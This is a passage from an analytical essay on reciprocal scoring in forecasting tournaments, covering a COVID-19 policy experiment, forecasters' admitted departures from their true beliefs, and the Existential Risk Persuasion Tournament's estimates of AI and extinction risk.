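| Federal mask mandate | 20,750 | 30,000 |
| Closing schools | 15,000 | 18,200 |
| Federal contact tracing | 8,500 | 18,300 |
| Ban on gatherings over 50 | 7,500 | 12,000 |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 0 | 15,000 |

Each published figure is apparently the median of the forecasters' individual estimates of the reduction. The right-hand column instead subtracts one group median from another, and the median forecaster may differ between the two questions. Most forecasters seem to have thought that the vaccine prize would save nobody in 2020, yet subtracting the medians gives 15,000 lives saved. In a similar exercise, it would be better to calculate each person's difference before taking the median.

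The forecasters' answers were coherent, which careless answers might not have been. They estimated that a ban on gatherings of more than 10 people would save more lives than a ban on those of more than 50. They also estimated that the short-term bundle would save fewer lives than its three parts added together, which makes sense if masks matter less when people stay at home.

Karger and colleagues put most weight on the agreement between the teams, which had no contact with each other. The rank correlation between their policy orderings was 0.83 for 2020, where 1 means identical orderings. They also report 0.85 for 2021, but that adds little because it covers only five policies. With agreement this close, another panel of similar people would probably give a similar ranking. The agreement doesn't show that the ranking is right, or that reciprocal scoring produced it. Both teams drew on the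 same kinds of published models and news stories, and each was paid to predict the other. Some agreement was also inevitable, since any sensible forecaster would rank a bundle of policies above its components. A third team paid a flat fee would have helped to show what the scoring contributed.

As a check, the authors compared the forecasters' ranking with later studies of actual government policies. Sharma and colleagues, whose co-authors included Monrad, studied 114 areas of Europe and found that restrictions on large gatherings were among the least effective measures and that strict mask rules probably did more than closing schools. Both findings fit the forecasts, as does the weak evidence other researchers found that contact tracing worked. But several studies also found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. The authors reply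 that the order in their question was stricter than most American ones and closer to those in China, Israel and Australia. That may well be right, but differences in definition large enough to explain the mismatch would also make the matches weaker support for the forecasts. Officials would have needed a reliable answer most on stay-at-home orders, given the burden they impose.

### The forecasts that did resolve

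The two baseline questions, on total deaths in 2020 and 2021, could be checked against real outcomes, and the forecasters did badly on both.

The forecasters' median for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and the reported total was just under 379,000. They made their forecasts in August, when seven months of deaths were already on record, so the whole error came from the last five months. Karger and colleagues describe the outcome as close to the forecasters' 75th percentile. In their appendix, however, that percentile is 333,000 and the 95th is 450,000, which places the outcome at roughly the 83rd. For 2021 the median forecast was 110,212. Almost 317,000 people had died that year by 29 September, nearly three times the median and already more than the forecasters' 95th percentile of 300,000.

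Both tests concern the same pandemic, so they aren't independent, and other projections for 2020 were similar as late as September, according to the paper. But reciprocal scoring can't penalise errors that everyone shares. A forecaster who expected 380,000 deaths and knew that her colleagues expected about 280,000 would have lost money by reporting her own estimate. The errors also affect the policy estimates. If masks prevent a given share of deaths, forecasters who expect too few deaths will also expect masks to save too few lives. The ranking of policies could still be right, but the estimates of lives saved probably aren't.

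### What the forecasters admitted

After the tournament the organisers asked participants, anonymously, whether they had reported their true beliefs. Of the 19 who completed the survey, 12 said they always had and seven said they sometimes had not. Participants could give more than one reason for departing from their beliefs:

| Reason | Forecasters |
|---|---|
| My team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if inaccurate | 7 |
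| I could see patterns in how forecasters would respond | 5 |
| The other team might be biased in a particular direction | 4 |
| I might have information that the other team lacked | 3 |

The most common reason is herding on the running median, which forecasters could see after the first four days. The three forecasters who thought they had extra information describe the case where the method gives people a reason to leave out what they know.

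The seven forecasters whose reports differed from their beliefs put the average difference at 15 per cent, which Karger and colleagues call minimal. On a baseline of 285,000 deaths, that is about 43,000 deaths, more than the estimated effect of any single policy. The policy estimates may be less distorted than this suggests, because each is the difference between a baseline and a policy forecast, and shading both in the same direction cancels most of the distortion. The median may also have barely moved, since most forecasters reported honestly. Still, more than a third of a hand-picked group noticed, on their first try, that they could score better by departing from their beliefs.

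### Later tests

Nobody appears to have replicated either study. Lehmann's May 2025 review of the field lists no other test of reciprocal scoring. The closest thing to a second result is a trial that Karger and colleagues ran about a year before the main experiment, with different people and questions. They also found no significant difference from Brier scoring, but they describe the trial as underpowered, so it is even weaker evidence that the two methods are equal.

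In the most relevant later experiment, on rare events (Atanasov and colleagues, 2025), proxy scoring helped about as much as Brier scoring. Karger and Tetlock co-wrote the paper, so it isn't independent evidence, and Lehmann reports the direction of the result but not its size. The result still extends the case for scoring against a stand-in to the small probabilities that matter in forecasts of catastrophe. In the same experiment, participants who gave their probabilities by choosing from lists of yes-or-no options took twice as long as those who used other formats, such as typing a number, and more of them dropped out.

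An experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), which Lehmann also describes, measured effort more directly. Participants had to work out which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the "true" one, and could see a marble from the true box by doing an extra, unpaid task. Those betting on the right answer did the most extra tasks, those whose pay depended on other participants' bets did fewer, and those on a fixed reward did the fewest. The 2021 experiment found no such difference in effort, perhaps because its prizes were small and it limited research to five minutes a question.

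Other researchers have asked whether closeness to a crowd identifies good forecasters. The Telling the Future blog, in *the forecasting proficiency test*, describes scores based on this closeness as almost as effective as scores based on outcomes. But when Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2023) applied such proxy scores to two past tournaments, the scores barely predicted accuracy in one and predicted it extremely well in the other. Lehmann could find no explanation for the difference. *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes* scored language models against an aggregate of other models' forecasts and found a strong correlation with scores based on outcomes. Results like these support using intersubjective accuracy to measure skill more than they support basing pay on it because, as Lehmann points out, people might have made different forecasts if they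 had known they would be scored against one another.

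## How the Forecasting Research Institute has used it

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist and Karger is research director, used reciprocal scoring in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for questions about threats to humanity's survival as far ahead as 2100. The tournament grew out of a plan that Karger and colleagues published that March in their paper on judgements of existential risk.

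### The plan

The plan is based on the view that officials need more than probabilities. Somebody has to choose the questions, explain the answers and decide how to act on them, and ordinary tournaments reward none of that work. Karger and his co-authors wanted to score all of it using other people's judgements.

The authors called the simplest version shadowing. Forecasters who answer a question that will take years to resolve also predict the other team's median answer, and they learn within days how close they came. The authors expected this quick feedback to make people more careful about distant events, but they had no data yet.

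To find good questions, teams would build conditional trees, which break a distant catastrophe into earlier events that resolve within a few years. A panel of superforecasters would then estimate the chance of the catastrophe with and without each event. An event is worth asking about if it changes the panel's estimates a lot and leaves its members in closer agreement. The proposed score, leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, is

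evidence ratio = (difference between the mean forecasts with and without the event) / (average standard deviation of the forecasts in the two cases).

In the paper's illustration, the chance of annual world economic growth above 15 per cent by 2045 is 45 per cent if AI does well on a software engineering test by 2030, and 10 per cent if it doesn't. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 points in both cases, the ratio of the 35-point gap to the standard deviation is 3.5. The chance of such growth is 15 per cent whether or not the Red Sox win the World Series, so that question scores zero. But herding can inflate the ratio. If panel members copied one another until the standard deviation halved, the ratio would double to 7 even though nobody had learned anything.

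Teams would earn credit for explanations that improve other people's forecasts. Suppose a reader moves from 30 to 50 per cent after reading a team's argument. If the event happens, her Brier score falls from 0.49 to 0.25 and the team gains 0.24. If it doesn't, her score rises from 0.09 to 0.25 and the team loses 0.16. The authors deliberately made this part of the plan depend on questions that resolve, because otherwise a persuasive team could win by misleading everyone.

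For policies, teams would predict each other's estimates of the absolute reduction in the probability of disaster if the government adopted a policy immediately. By this measure, halving a 1-in-1,000 risk removes a hundred times as much danger as halving a 1-in-100,000 risk. Karger and his co-authors concede that two teams can agree because they share a misconception. They think this problem is worse for policies than for explanations, since no outcome can expose a mistake about a policy's effect.

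They also estimated what the whole programme might achieve. If ordinary expert advice lowered a 10 per cent risk of extinction to 8 per cent, their methods might lower it to 5.7 per cent. They call these numbers guesswork. They also wrote that intersubjective scores deserve credibility only when they demonstrably reduce noise or bias in forecasts, or help to predict things that researchers can measure. This rule is more useful than the estimates for judging what came later.

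### How the tournament worked

In the recruiting notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers asked for people willing to forecast risks from AI, biology, climate and nuclear war over periods from less than three years to more than thirty. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. The organisers used two parts of the plan, shadowing and persuasion.

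Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes four stages in which participants worked in teams to refine their forecasts and reasons. Each team wrote a rationale summarising its members' main arguments. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* mentions bonus payments for people who wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. One participant, commenting under the announcement, recalled earning money for good performance and "for just keeping at it".

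Reciprocal scoring covered forecasts for years after 2030. On each of these questions, a participant gave her own forecast and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Her reciprocal score depended on those predictions.

The tournament asked each expert for both her own forecast and a prediction of other people's forecasts, whereas the 2021 rule asked for only one number. An expert who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 12 per cent could report that figure and still score well by predicting that superforecasters would say 2 per cent, so she had no reason to move her own forecast towards theirs. But she also had no direct financial reason to think hard about the risk itself, because this part of the reward depended on how well she predicted what others thought. The organisers had to hope that studying other people's reasoning, and having to defend her own,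 would improve her own forecast as well.

### Who predicted other people best

The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 and 1 per cent. Nobody yet knows which group is closer to the truth, so the institute looked at whether the people with the best reciprocal scores tended to give higher or lower estimates.

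Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates for every source of risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the figures for extinction from any cause by 2100. Among superforecasters, the top fifth by intersubjective accuracy put the risk at 0.4 per cent and the bottom fifth at 7 per cent. Among experts, the estimates were 1.1 and 32 per cent. Hadshar gives a similar comparison for AI, where a catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years and extinction means a population below 5,000.

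| Median forecast for AI by 2100 | Whole group | Top fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

The top fifth consists of sixteen superforecasters and five AI experts. The median of five forecasts is one person's answer, so the expert figures could easily have come out differently. Reviewers for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, apparently wanted more statistical inference from the tournament's working paper. A comment under the institute's announcement lists this among the suggestions not followed in the published version.

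Superforecasters as a group also had better reciprocal scores than experts. Hadshar notes that the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts, but superforecasters were better at predicting those of superforecasters. She points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social circle and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Their advantage may come from knowing their colleagues and have little to do with general accuracy.

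### Understanding or projection

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the pattern as a modest reason to favour the lower estimates. The forecasters who best predict their opponents' forecasts plausibly understand their opponents' arguments best, and they still think the risk is low.

The same pattern could arise if people project their own views onto others. Someone who knows little about a panel can reasonably treat her own opinion as a sample of what people like her think. But if everyone does this, the people whose views are furthest from the median will predict it worst, whoever is right about the risk.

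When probabilities are small, measuring intersubjective accuracy in percentage points would favour people with low estimates, even if they understood their opponents no better than anyone else. Suppose the panel's median is 1 per cent. A forecaster who believes 0.1 per cent and expects others to agree misses by 0.9 percentage points. One who believes 30 per cent and also expects agreement misses by 29 points, and after squaring, her penalty is about a thousand times as large. Someone who guesses too low can miss by at most 1 point, because no forecast can be below zero.

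Most of the lopsidedness disappears when the errors are measured as ratios. The sceptic is off by a factor of 10 and the pessimist by a factor of 30, so the pessimist's squared error on a logarithmic scale is only about twice as large. The same quintile figures therefore mean quite different things depending on the scale, and anyone using them as evidence about extinction needs to know which scale the scores used.

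Whether projection can easily explain the result depends on the scale used for scoring. In the table, the best predictors among the superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.088 per cent, less than a quarter of their group's median of 0.38 per cent. If they had projected their own view onto others, their predictions would have been well below both that median and the experts' 3 per cent. On a logarithmic scale that would have hurt their scores, so projection alone would not put them in the top fifth. In percentage points, their errors would have been tiny compared with those of someone who projected 20 per cent, so projection could easily explain their ranking.

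In their 2025 journal paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of that risk, as they would if they were projecting their own views onto others. These proponents also made particularly extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views when they have less reason to expect embarrassing feedback.

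That is a plausible explanation for the extreme forecasts, but misjudging other people's opinions is a separate error from misjudging AI. A specialist who finds an argument compelling may overestimate how many people it will persuade, even if the argument is sound. It would help to compare the sceptics' errors as ratios. If a sceptic believes 0.01 per cent and expects everyone else to say 0.05 per cent when they say 0.4, her estimate is too low by a factor of eight. She has projected her own view onto others about as badly as many pessimists have, though her error is only 0.35 percentage points.

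### Two panels that disagree

The groups had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but neither changed the other's views much. According to the institute's announcement, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

Participants' comments suggest that the format was partly to blame for the deadlock. One described a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, waits of more than a week for feedback, and notes from others that seemed hastily written. Another doubted that comment threads were adequate for such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Better conversations might have produced more agreement, so the deadlock doesn't prove that argument couldn't resolve the disagreement.

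The disagreement between experts and superforecasters about extinction from AI exposes a limit of reciprocal scoring. In the COVID-19 policy tournament, the organisers had recruited two teams of the same kind of people, and the teams largely agreed. On extinction from AI, the two groups' medians differed by a factor of eight. Under the 2021 rule, an expert scored against a superforecaster panel would do best to report about 0.38 per cent, and a superforecaster scored against an expert panel would do best to report about 3 per cent. The organiser's choice of target panel would therefore largely have determined the answer.

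The 2022 plan suggested that if teams diverged, they should do another round, with each team predicting how the other had reacted to the first. But after four months of discussion, both sides had already had a good chance to hear the other's case. Another round might show how well they understood it, but wouldn't give them a new reason to accept it.

Merging the groups into one panel would hide the problem, because the combined median depends on how many people come from each group. The median would also shift as people left. About 19 per cent of superforecasters and 51 per cent of experts dropped out, as another commenter noted, which raised the superforecasters' share of the pool from 53 to about 65 per cent. The groups also differed in more than expertise. About 42 per cent of the experts and 9 per cent of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in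 which concern about existential risk is common.

The wording of a question can shift a panel's median even when its members agree. In a separate survey of the public, the institute found that extinction estimates were about six orders of magnitude lower when people were asked for odds, such as 1 in a million, than when they were asked for percentages. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought tournament participants were probably less susceptible. Reciprocal scores couldn't reveal such an effect, because the forecasters and the target panel answer in the same format.

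### The questions that have resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. In September 2025 the institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which compares those answers with the forecasts.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts.

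Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
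| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Experts had also expected nearly twice as much direct air capture of carbon dioxide as superforecasters had, and both forecasts were far too high. In these examples, experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

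A forecaster who gave AI a 60 per cent chance of Olympiad gold by July 2025 would have had a Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.95 for one who said 2.3 per cent (lower is better). Under the 2021 rule, with a superforecaster panel whose median was 2.3 per cent, the first forecaster would have done worse, with a penalty of 0.33 compared with 0 for the second. The tournament asked for predictions of other people's forecasts separately from forecasters' own, so the first forecaster would have avoided that penalty if she knew how sceptical the superforecasters were.

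These results also bear on whether extinction forecasts deserve more trust when they come from people who are good at predicting others' forecasts. As a group, superforecasters were better at predicting others' forecasts, as measured by reciprocal scores, but were not clearly more accurate on short-run questions. For individuals, Hadshar cites evidence that the two skills are correlated over short periods, but leaves open whether this holds for long-range questions.

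The institute also checked whether the most accurate short-run forecasters held particular views about long-run risk, and all the correlations were close to zero. If people who predict others well are simply better forecasters, accurate short-run forecasters might be expected to give lower risks too, but only slightly. Suppose intersubjective accuracy has a correlation of 0.3 with short-run accuracy and −0.3 with estimates of extinction risk, and nothing else connects short-run accuracy to those estimates. Short-run accuracy and risk estimates would then have a correlation of only −0.09. With 169 people, sampling error alone is about 0.08, so the tournament could easily have missed it.

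A more direct test would compare participants' intersubjective scores with their accuracy on the resolved questions. The 2022 plan made this kind of evidence a condition for trusting such scores. The two posts on the results cover only short-run accuracy. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030 and will allow the same test over eight years.

### Later work

Karger and Tetlock later helped to write the Forecasting Proficiency Test (2024), which identifies talented forecasters partly by how close their forecasts are to those of others. An organiser could use such a test to choose members of a target panel without waiting for questions to resolve.

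*About FRI* lists methods to "incentivize truthful long-run forecasts" among the institute's innovations. It also describes panels on AI progress, bioweapons and nuclear risk, and conditional forecasts meant to identify promising policies. But an organiser can pay a panel a flat fee to answer questions like these, so readers can't tell from a forecast's subject how the forecasters were rewarded.
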